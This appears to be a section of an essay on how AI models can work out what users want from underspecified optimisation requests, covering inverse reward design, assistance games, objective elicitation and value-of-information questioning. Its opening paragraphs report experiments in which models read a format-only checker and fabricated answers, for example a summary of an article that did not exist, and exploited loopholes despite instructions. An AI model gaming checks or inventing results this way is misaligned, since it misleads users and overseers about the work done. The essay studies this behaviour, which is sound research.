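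One of the eight settings closely resembles the situation of an assistant with missing data. The model had to complete several small tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the program that checked the results tested only the format of the answer. Some models invented an answer, much like the invented airline costs in the previous section. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, read the checking program and then wrote a summary of an article that didn't exist. When the instructions allowed the models to skip a task they couldn't do, the rate of invention fell below 3 per cent for all but Grok 4, where it was 7 per cent. The leading models in this experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but it is still worth giving the assistant an acceptable way to report that something is missing, because this is easy to do.

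Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried telling the models not to use the specific loophole in each setting. This generally lowered the rate, but not to zero. They point out that such instructions would probably work less well in real use, where nobody would know all the loopholes in advance. Dantzig's list of banned foods had the same weakness, since he could not know in advance every food he would need to ban.

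### Reading the stated goal as evidence

If people can't write complete objectives, a machine could stop assuming that they have. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a stated objective is only evidence of what the designer wants, written with particular situations in mind. They compare this to conversation. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said "all".

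Their method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the situations they had in mind. Let w* be the true objective, w̃ the stated one, and M̃ the environment the designer was thinking of. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃]),

where β says how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true objective, given the stated one. If two candidates rate every plan in M̃ the same, the stated objective provides no evidence for one over the other.

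Suppose the food bank's manager wrote "maximise parcels delivered" during a period when the weekly budget was $1,200. The goal might really be parcels, or it might be households served. With $1,200 the two goals agree on every affordable plan, since the money buys at most 300 parcels in A. The manager's wording therefore can't tell them apart. With $2,000 they disagree:

| Plan | Value if the goal is parcels | Value if the goal is households served |
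|---|---|---|
| 500 in A, 0 in B | 500 | 400 |
| 400 in A, 40 in B | 440 | 440 |

An assistant that took the words literally would choose the first plan, while a cautious one would compare the worst cases, 400 and 440, and choose the second plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this combination of inference and caution on a simulated robot. The designer's reward covered grass, dirt and a target, but the test maps also contained lava, which made up 5 per cent of the terrain. A robot that followed the reward as written often drove through the lava. The cautious robot mostly avoided it, even when it had no category for lava and only had unfamiliar raw readings to go on. It did less well when a program first sorted the terrain into the known categories, because that program could mistake lava for the target.

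But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed that idea. In one example, Alice sets up a program to buy plane tickets and adjusts its objective until it picks the right flight, a direct one for $7. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to say so, because the program never chose one. The program cannot infer this preference from her stated objective, but it can offer her two objectives, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth the extra $2 to her.

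In simulations, as few as five answers to random questions, each with a few options, led to better choices than the original method, and well-chosen questions did better still. The test was favourable because the simulated people answered according to the same formula that the program used to interpret their answers. Real people may make other kinds of mistakes.

### Assistance games

An assistance game takes this further by making the person part of the problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ whose value only the human knows, though both start out knowing how likely each value is. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so no separate rule is needed to make them do so.

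In their example, a human wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, two paperclips are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would do best to make two paperclips if only her own items counted. But a robot that saw her do this would probably conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

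Someone who makes a request to a formalising assistant is also partly teaching it, and the assistant should interpret the request that way. A manager who includes the word "fairly" probably expects it to change the plan, which counts against reading the request as a plain household count.

Solving such games is hard because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about θ. Most early work used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so problem size may now be less of an obstacle.

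### What contracts leave unsaid

Lawyers and economists have studied incomplete instructions for much longer than computer scientists have. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions, like contracts, are incomplete, and for similar reasons. People can't think of every circumstance, writing down the ones they do think of takes effort, and some things that matter are impossible to measure or describe precisely. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

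Human contracts work despite being incomplete because law and custom fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but if one appears in the way, the worker walks around it because she knows that people would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Adding a rule about vases isn't a general solution, since the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, a broken vase may not matter, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine must be able to predict what a community would consider wrong.

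Language models have learned much about such expectations from text, so an assistant today could reasonably supply the one-parcel rule, as long as it tells the manager. "Fairly" is harder to interpret because reasonable people in the same community disagree about what it requires.

The economics of contracts also suggests that strongly rewarding what is easy to measure can do harm. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a solver could be given a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. If the food bank set a target of at least 400 households, it could meet it by spending $1,600 in area A and decide separately how to spend the other $400, perhaps on better food.

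### What asking can solve

An assistant that can ask questions has an advantage over the robot in the lava world, which could only be cautious. If the plausible goals lead to the same plan, as they do for the food bank at $1,200, the assistant can go ahead. Otherwise, it can show the manager how the plans differ and ask which one is right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some theoretical support for repeated consultation. If the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, a person who keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment can guarantee improvement, up to a point. If the machine also leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged, repeated updates can lead to the best state. These requirements are demanding, and the result also assumes that the person always knows what matters most.

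Asking works only for possibilities the assistant has considered. Inverse reward design can't be expected to find the true objective unless that objective, or one close to it, is among the initial candidates. Alice's program could ask about overnight flights because somebody had included them in its list of features. An assistant that had never considered that a household might receive two parcels would have no reason to ask about it.

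Assistance games also assume that the human knows the goal, and this is still part of the standard definition in recent work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). If the food bank's manager has not yet decided how to weigh the two areas against each other, there is no hidden value of θ to discover, and the assistant's questions may help create the preference they are supposed to reveal.

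Finally, the goal may belong to several people who disagree. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that classic impossibility results about voting apply when a robot serves more than one person, and that people may misrepresent their preferences to get a better outcome. They study a game in which people reveal what they want through their own choices, so that they have to give something up to mislead the robot, and they explore how far this discourages it. Telling an assistant what you want carries no such penalty, so a volunteer from area B who exaggerates the need there loses nothing and may gain some parcels.

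## Finding out what the person wants

The food bank's manager stated three aims in one sentence, but may care just as much about others and not have thought to mention them. The assistant therefore needs a way to prompt the manager to mention any others.

### Opening questions

Before asking about aims, the assistant should find out what the manager can decide. The manager may control only the number of parcels for each area, or also what goes into a parcel and how it reaches people. A solver can't optimise a choice that has no decision variable. The assistant should also find out who else has a say. If a board sets the budget, the $2,000 is a limit, but if the manager sets it, the budget is another decision.

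The period can change the answer too. Suppose the manager expects only $1,200 next week, with the same need. Planning one week at a time, the food bank delivers 440 parcels this week and 300 next week, 740 in all. Planning both weeks together, it skips the 40 parcels for area B, saves $400 and sends 400 parcels to area A each week, for a total of 800. (B then gets nothing in either week, which the manager may like even less than the original plan.)

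The assistant should also ask what the deliveries are for. Checkland and Poulter (2010), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, recommend describing any purposeful activity as "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R". The food bank might get food to households in need, by delivering parcels in two areas, in order to help them through the week. Stating the purpose separately from the method makes it easier to think of other methods, which a solver can't find unless someone mentions them. If households in B could collect their parcels from a local hall, and this halved the cost to $5 per parcel, the $400 left after serving A would pay for 80 parcels instead of 40.

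### What people leave out

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether people can list what matters in a decision they know well, as a food bank manager might be expected to do. The participants were business students, and the decisions affected their own lives. Each student first wrote down every relevant objective they could think of. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30 and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives without a match were the ones they had omitted. Finally, the students ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

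| | Study 1: choosing an MBA programme | Study 2: choosing an MBA programme | Study 3: choosing a summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with usable answers | 62 full-time MBA students | 70 executive MBA students | 28 first-year MBA students |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the participant's own list (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
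| Left out (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues summarise the omissions as nearly half, though the averages come to slightly more than half.

Many of the missing objectives were important. In the first study, 71 per cent of the participants had left out at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent had left out the most important one. These participants ranked their objectives straight after comparing the two lists, so they might have favoured the ones they had thought of themselves. In the second study, participants therefore ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of. The figures rose to 79 and 35 per cent.

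The students in the third study were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think, received a reminder partway through, and could consult other people, but they still missed more than half of their objectives. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. The researchers also added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It averaged only 2.9, so the students weren't just approving whatever they saw.

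A long master list could inflate the count of objectives that people missed. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing one's résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers, and a student who had thought of one might not have claimed credit for the other. Bond and colleagues think the count is biased downwards instead, because participants were generous in claiming matches. One participant matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. The researchers acknowledge that the studies don't show whether people with fuller lists make better decisions.

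Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst and one of the three researchers, found something similar at a company. In 1995 he began working with Seagate Software, which a disc-drive maker was assembling from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking about their hopes for the company and then about particular groups such as customers and shareholders. Afterwards he sent each executive a list of their objectives to correct. The combined lists contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, and only one had mentioned more than half. One of the objectives, being a good corporate citizen, came from a single executive.

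The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but they didn't tick the objectives one by one, so the case is weaker evidence about individual memory than the student studies. It is still a good reason to interview more than one person. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney advises collecting each person's list separately, because people in a group tend to anchor on one another's thoughts. The assistant could ask the manager, "Who else knows these deliveries well?" and then put the same open question to a driver and a volunteer from each area before any of them sees the others' answers.

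### Prompts that help

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a longer list, and then asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 36 per cent said they had thought too little and 49 per cent said they had thought about too narrow a range of things. The data from 2008 supported both explanations. When the researchers sorted the first study's master list into four categories, participants had come up with an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst.

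Category names may help people think of objectives they would otherwise miss. In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. After seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added an average of 4.5 more, which they rated about as important as the earlier ones. But they had also had a second chance to think, which alone might have helped.

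In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had only one attempt at listing their objectives. Those who had headings from the start wrote 12.7 objectives on average, against 9.2 for those without help, but both groups missed 7.9 of the objectives they later ticked. The headings apparently made people more specific without leading them to cover a wider range. A third group, which started from four sample objectives, missed 10.8. After adjustment for the samples, this group wrote hardly any more objectives than the unaided group. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

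In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts.

| Prompt | Objectives added (average) | Participants who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning that people usually miss more than half | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, and a request for at least three more | 3.08 | 86.5% |
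| Warning, and a request for at least six more | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, and a request for at least nine more | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

The warning also told participants that the missing objectives are usually just as important and that most people can find more without much extra effort. It made a large difference, and adding headings did not reliably improve the results further. Participants rated the added objectives almost as highly as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28). However, the improvement was measured by counting entries, and the second experiment showed that a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. Some people who had to find nine more objectives may have split one aim into several.

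For the food bank, I would turn these findings into a sequence of questions.

The first question should be open and give no examples: "What would you like this week's deliveries to achieve? Please list everything that matters, even if it is hard to measure." A good follow-up is, "Most people leave out about half of what matters to them on the first try, and the missing things are often just as important. You have given me three. Can you think of three more?" Asking only "Is there anything else?" will probably produce very little. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to roughly double the first list.

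The assistant can next prompt the person with general topics by asking, "Is there anything to add about the households, the volunteers, the donors or the weeks after this one?" It should wait until the end to show a list of objectives from other food banks and ask which apply. A language model can write such a list in seconds, so it is easy to offer one too early.

The participants in these experiments were students, many of them doing a class exercise. A manager who needs a plan by noon may not put up with four rounds of questions. The next section discusses how an assistant can calculate which question is worth asking. Managers will also form some wishes only when they see a trial plan, however good the interview was.

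### Ends and means

A fuller list of what the manager wants will mix what Keeney calls fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, as life and health do, with means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve fundamental ones. In his example of an oil pipeline, following safety procedures contributes to sound construction, which reduces accidents and so saves lives and avoids environmental damage. A model that gave credit for both following the procedures and saving lives would count the same benefit twice.

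To tell ends from means, Keeney recommends asking "Why do I care about this?" about each item on the list. The answer is often something nobody had written down. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he observes that people who develop air-pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of various pollutants. Asking the people affected what they value would also bring up health, visibility and jobs.

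The food bank manager's reason for wanting to "keep costs down" determines where the phrase belongs in the model. If the manager says it because the food bank has only $2,000, the phrase describes a budget limit that the model already contains, so the plan remains 400 parcels in A and 40 in B.

If the manager wants to have money left for next week, saving is a means of helping households later. The model should then cover next week as well, but it shouldn't also reward low spending. Suppose any money left over would buy parcels in B next week at $10 each. A dollar would then help as many households next week as it does in B this week, and the manager might not mind which week it is spent. But a model that counted next week's households and also subtracted a little for every dollar spent this week would hold back all 40 of this week's parcels for B, so those households would wait and nobody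 would gain.

Low spending can also be a goal in itself, at least for this decision. Perhaps unspent money goes back to the city, which uses it for a homeless shelter. The model then needs a value for each returned dollar, measured in households served. If returning a dollar is worth less than a tenth of a household served, the food bank should spend the whole budget. If it is worth between a tenth and a quarter, the food bank should serve only area A and return $400. Above a quarter, the best plan is to send no parcels at all. A manager who finds that plan absurd has learned that the value is too high.

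Asking "why?" repeatedly has to stop somewhere. The manager wants to help households so that nobody in the city goes hungry, and wants that for some broader reason. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, one test is whether the alternatives under consideration include everything the decision-maker could do to affect the objective. If the objective were to end hunger in the city, the manager would have to consider campaigns, cookery classes and much else besides parcels. "Help households in need" is a good place to stop for a decision about this week's deliveries, even though it would be a means in a larger decision.

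### When there is no agreed goal

All of this assumes that the aims exist and that good questions will bring them out. For problems that involve many people, some planners and systems researchers have long disagreed. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, called problems of social policy "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science can handle. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, and that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" to social problems without first imposing severe qualifications. If they are right, "fairly" has no correct meaning for further questions to uncover.

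Peter Checkland reached a similar view through practical work. He started with systems engineering, which defines a system's objectives and then designs the system to meet them, but found it too limited for human situations. An encyclopedia entry, *Soft Systems Methodology*, quotes him as saying that pursuing objectives that can be taken as given is "very much the occasional special case".

Checkland and Poulter describe a new headteacher who must decide who should provide school meals. The county's catering company provides them now, but one of its staff is leaving to start her own firm and wants the contract. Some teachers support her and others prefer the current arrangement. Some parents want more nutritious meals at no extra cost, while the pupils like burgers and chips. The chairman of the governors, who runs a catering company himself, thinks the school could make a profit. An assistant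 that asked for "the school's objective" would get a different answer from each of them.

Checkland and Poulter's method is to build several models, each based on a single point of view, and to use them to structure a discussion. The participants look for an accommodation, meaning a change that people with conflicting views can live with even if they don't agree on a goal.

Optimisation models can also serve this purpose if the assistant states the assumptions behind each one. The equal-share plan (222 and 111) and the plan that serves the most households (400 and 40) are each optimal subject to a stated qualification, which is roughly what Rittel and Webber demand. Volunteers from the two areas could compare the plans and perhaps settle on something in between, such as 250 and 100, without agreeing on what "fair" means. Many requests are much tamer than the school-meals problem. For example,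 somebody who wants the shortest route for one delivery van probably has a goal that the assistant can write down.

Even with this reply, somebody still has to choose which points of view get a model. A combined list of objectives, like the one at Seagate, doesn't determine how much each objective should count. The Seagate executives worked for the same company, but people with opposing interests might accept the list and then fight over the weights. Checkland and Poulter also insist that the group has to do the learning, and that nobody could reduce their approach to steps for "an intelligently programmed robot". Language models don't need a fixed series of steps, so that part of the objection is weaker than it was in 2010. But if the assistant talks only to the manager, the volunteers learn nothing from the conversation.

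The assistant also has to decide whose goals to write down. Checkland and Poulter distinguish the client, who causes a study to happen, from the issue owners, who have a concern about the situation or a stake in the outcome. They count the client as one issue owner but "very definitely" not the only one. They criticise a manager at the RAND Corporation for saying that its analysts serve a decision-taker who legitimately holds power, because this leaves out everyone else's view.

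For the food bank, a reasonable compromise is to let the manager approve the solver's objective, provided the manager has authority over the $2,000, and to keep a separate record of what other people want. The record should distinguish what the households in B said from what the manager believes they want. Bond and colleagues similarly advise public agencies to send every stakeholder the combined list and explain how it accounts for that person's objectives. The assistant can start by asking, "Who will this plan affect, and which of them might object to it?" If the answer reveals a dispute about who has the right to decide, the assistant should point this out before solving anything, because choosing an objective would mean taking a side.

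### A language model as interviewer

*Can An LLM Elicit Information From Users In Simple Optimization Modelling Dialogues?* (Abdullin, Molla-Aliod and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of whether a language model can conduct this kind of interview. The test used 25 word problems from NL4Opt, with two generated conversations for each. In one, GPT-4 had not seen the problem and interviewed a simulated client, a second copy of GPT-4 that had the full text. In the other, which served as a benchmark, GPT-4 saw the problem and wrote both sides of the conversation in one go. Five computer science students rated the 50 conversations from 1 to 5, with three raters for each.

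| Average rating or length | Interviewer had not seen the problem | Interviewer had seen the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's success | 4.39 | 4.65 |
| Simulated user's success | 4.21 | 4.63 |
| Coherence of the whole conversation | 4.31 | 4.72 |
| Number of turns | 19.5 | 15.0 |

The uninformed interviewer did nearly as well as the informed one, but the raters often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the interviewer's success, kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.65 between pairs of raters, and for one rater it was zero with each of the other four. Ratings of individual turns agreed even less. The low values may be partly because most scores were high, since kappa tends to be low when raters use only a small part of the scale. Even so, a difference of a quarter of a point means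 little when raters disagree this much.

The simulated user also had help that a real client would lack. Whenever the interviewer summarised the problem, another model compared the summary with the original text and flagged any mistakes to the simulated user. The raters judged only the conversations. Abdullin and colleagues left building and solving the optimisation models to future work, so the ratings don't show how many interviews would have led to a correct plan.

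The researchers also looked for recurring faults. In a sample conversation with the owner of a mug company, the interviewer collected the profit and materials for each of three sizes but never confirmed that the owner wanted to know how many of each to make. In other conversations, the interviewer kept asking the same kind of question after several negative answers. One conversation included a strawberry-picking day of 8,000 minutes, although a day has 1,440.

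This was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The test would be just as unrealistic with a better interviewer, because the simulated user had a complete description of the problem in front of it and could not forget an objective. When the interviewer asked near the end of the mug conversation whether there were any other restrictions or rules, the simulated user correctly answered that there were none, but a real owner might well give the same answer and be wrong.

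## Choosing questions and deciding when to stop asking

The opening questions in the previous section suit almost any client, so the manager's answers will still leave the assistant with gaps specific to this request, such as what "fairly" means and whether unspent money carries over to next week. There may be dozens of these gaps, and a busy manager will answer questions about only a few.

### A cycle of questions

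An assistant can work through the gaps in a cycle:

1. List the gaps that remain in the request.
2. Write several candidate questions about them.
3. Choose one question and ask it.
4. Use the answer to rule out readings of the request, and add any new gaps that it opens.
5. Ask another question or stop.

The fourth step can make the list longer. If the manager explains that "fairly" means area B mustn't feel forgotten, the assistant can drop the plain household count, but it then needs to know how many parcels would be enough for B. Most research concerns the third step, choosing a question, and the fifth, deciding when to stop.

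### Questions that split the readings

One approach is to choose the question that should leave the least uncertainty about what the person meant. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each reading and the sum runs over all of them. Eight equally likely readings have an entropy of 3 bits, and a single certain reading has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

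EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

Suppose the manager's sentence has eight equally likely readings. A yes-or-no question yields one bit of information if the answer would be "yes" under four of them and "no" under the other four. Asking whether one particular reading is right yields only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be "no" and leave seven readings. When the readings are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question is therefore the one that splits them most evenly. Questions with more possible answers can yield more information. At the extreme, the assistant could list all eight readings and ask which is right, but the manager would have to study them all. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) recommend questions that have few possible answers and still divide the readings evenly.

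Their method uses a language model to generate a varied sample of solutions that fit the request so far, so it doesn't need a ready-made list of interpretations. The model also generates several candidate questions and works out how each would be answered if each solution were the right one. It then asks the question whose answers would split the solutions most evenly. They tested this on an animal-guessing game, with 20 sample animals and five candidate questions per round. GPT-3.5-turbo found the animal in fewer rounds this way than when it generated a question directly or picked the best of five by its own judgement. Treating all the sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which favoured some animals for no good reason.

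The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which is more capable, and today's language models may need less help of this kind. For the food bank, the assistant could sample ten different optimisation models of the manager's sentence and look for a question that separates five of them from the other five.

Developers can also use information gain to train a model to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a training method called CIGAsk. After each question, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is larger when the reply increases the logarithm of that probability more. In one example, a user wants the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers two years. An untrained model asked for "more context", received a rephrased version of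 the same request, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

This reward teaches a model how to ask but not when, so CIGAsk adds a second reward. The model gains 0.3 points for asking at least once about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. On a set of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked about only 17 per cent of the ambiguous ones. The untrained model, when told it could choose whether to ask, asked about 41 per cent of the clear requests and 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy score was 0.31 when it was not allowed to ask, but 0.18 when it had to ask about every request.

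### Questions that would change the plan

Information gain has a weakness when used to choose questions for planning, because it counts all uncertainty equally. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the food bank's van holds 450 parcels or 600, and considers the two equally likely. Asking would gain one bit of information. But no plan under consideration needs the van to carry more than 440 parcels, so the answer can't affect the decision.

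The value of information measures how much better the decision should become. The idea dates from the decision theory of the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the person has goal θ, and let U(θ, a) say how good plan a is for that goal. If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over plans a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

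If it asks question q and hears answer y, its probabilities change to b_y and it can choose again. The value of the question is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The assistant subtracts c, the cost of asking, from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. If no question's value is greater than its cost, the assistant stops asking and acts.

Suppose the food bank's goal is equally likely to be the total number of households served or the share of need met in the worse-served area. To put the two on one scale, we can score each plan as a fraction of the best attainable result, which is 440 households for the first goal and 55.5 per cent for the second.

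| Choice | Score if the goal is total households | Score if the goal is the worse-served area's share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 parcels in A, 40 in B | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 250 in A, 100 in B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 222 in A, 111 in B | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Ask first, then use the best plan for that goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should choose the equal-share plan, which averages 0.88. The compromise in the second row is no better. Asking first raises the average to 1, so the question is worth about 0.12. In half of all cases, asking keeps the food bank from serving only 333 households when it wanted to serve 440. That benefit is surely worth more than a minute of the manager's time.

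If the probability that the goal is total households rose from 50 to 72 per cent, the assistant would be less uncertain about the goal, and the question's information gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.85. But the value of asking would rise to 0.18, because the two main plans would then be about equally good. A question is worth most when the assistant is unsure which plan to choose, which is not always when it is most unsure what the person meant.

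These numbers depend on some generous assumptions. The scores treat a 10 per cent shortfall on either goal as equally bad, which the manager might dispute. The calculation also assumes that the manager's answer is reliable. If it were right only nine times in ten, the question would be worth 0.08. Finally, only two goals are listed, although the manager could have a third in mind.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost, it did at least as well as the best alternative, even though they tuned the alternatives separately for each combination. One alternative asked a fixed number of questions, which is too many for some requests and too few for others. Another asked until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which doesn't account for the stakes. The penalty for a wrong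 diagnosis was ten times that for a wrong guess about an animal, so diagnosis justified more questions.

The rule did badly when the penalty for asking was high. In a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored zero. One possible reason for the low score is that the model has to estimate all the probabilities itself, and its estimates for diagnosis were poorly calibrated.

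*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, methods designed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the paper's value-of-information method, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, the value-of-information method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

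Both teams' methods look only one question ahead, which can make them stop too early. For example, this week's plan may not change if the assistant learns only that unspent money carries over, or only that next week's budget is small. Learning both could justify holding money back, but an assistant that valued each question separately might ask neither.

An optimisation model makes part of the calculation easier, because a solver can compute the best plan under each reading and show how far the plans differ. *SAILOR* uses a solver in a similar way to rank questions about missing numbers (covered in a later section). For two or three readings of a small problem, the assistant can do the whole calculation in seconds, but it is difficult to know which readings to include.

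### A test of noticing gaps

Ge and colleagues built OR-Clarify to measure whether language models notice such gaps. They started with complete descriptions of optimisation problems and divided each into single facts. They left the business setting and all the numbers visible. Among the facts about objectives, rules and assumptions, they randomly hid about half of those that the visible text did not already imply. This produced 100 cases with 178 hidden facts, from one to five in each.

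They then sorted the hidden facts by importance. The core facts were the 75 that could change the problem itself, such as whether a delivery route must return to its start, and the 83 that could make the model incomplete or materially wrong, such as whether there is a penalty for unmet demand. The remaining 20 were secondary, such as whether a vehicle's schedule can run past midnight.

The model under test sees the incomplete description and questions a simulated user, who knows the hidden facts but reveals only what the current question asks for. When the model declares it is ready, or after 20 turns, another language model checks the transcript. The tested model gets credit for a fact only if it asked about that fact specifically or explicitly checked an assumption about it.

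A vague question such as "Is there anything else?" therefore earns nothing. OR-Clarify measures whether a model can think of the specific point that is missing. Bond and colleagues found that a well-worded general prompt can bring out several objectives that real people had forgotten, but OR-Clarify can't measure skill in writing such prompts, because its simulated user never forgets or volunteers anything.

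The main score is the percentage of runs in which the model recovered every core fact. Of four models tested without extra help, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 58.3 per cent with both open and multiple-choice questions. With multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 50.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 44.9 and GLM-5.1 43.4. All four asked only two or three questions per run in that format. They also made silent assumptions, Opus 4.8 about once every two runs and the others more often.

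Newer models do fairly well on a related test. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models incomplete requests based on 100 real freelance software jobs, let them question a simulated client, and then tested how well they understood the requirements. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3 and Claude Opus 5 84.0. These scores aren't comparable with those from OR-Clarify, because SWE-Clar gives partial credit and explicitly instructs the models to clarify important details. Each job also had about five requirements, so a model with an independent 87.5 per cent chance of understanding each one would understand all five only about half the time. GPT-6 Astra then delivered software that passed every check in 67 of the 100 jobs.

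### A ledger of gaps

Ge and colleagues also propose a method, InterOPT, that separates finding gaps from choosing questions. In the first stage, the language model searches for gaps in the six categories mentioned earlier and records them in a ledger, which persists from one turn to the next. For the food bank, the ledger might begin like this:

| Category | Gap |
|---|---|
| Objectives and trade-offs | What does "fairly" mean? |
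| Scope of the decision | Can the manager change what goes into a parcel? |
| Operating constraints | Can a household receive more than one parcel? |
| Time boundaries | Does unspent money carry over to next week? |
| Relationships between decisions | Can one van trip serve both areas? |
| Hard or soft rules | Is $2,000 an absolute limit? |

The model can add up to three gaps per turn. Each starts as "open" and becomes "asked" once the model has asked the user about it.

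In the second stage, the model either declares itself ready or writes three candidate questions, each tied to an open gap if there are any. A selection step then compares the questions, looking first for a possible change to the objective, then to the rules, then to the scope of the decision, and finally for the risk of a silent assumption. It gives less weight to purely mathematical details.

This order of priority is fixed, without calculating information gain or the value of information. For the food bank, it would probably put the question about "fairly" first, which agrees with the calculation above. In other cases it could waste a question, such as whether to count parcels or households when both lead to the same plan that week.

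Ge and colleagues compared InterOPT with several alternatives, using DeepSeek V4 Pro with every method and running each case five times. One alternative adds a separate reviewer that can reject the language model's output that it is ready. Three others adapt earlier systems: the interview stage of ORPilot, which builds complete optimisation models; GATE, which prompts a language model to ask informative questions; and a conversational assistant for interactive optimisation.

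| Format and method | Runs with every core fact recovered | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open questions** | | | |
| No added method | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Separate reviewer | 49.4% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
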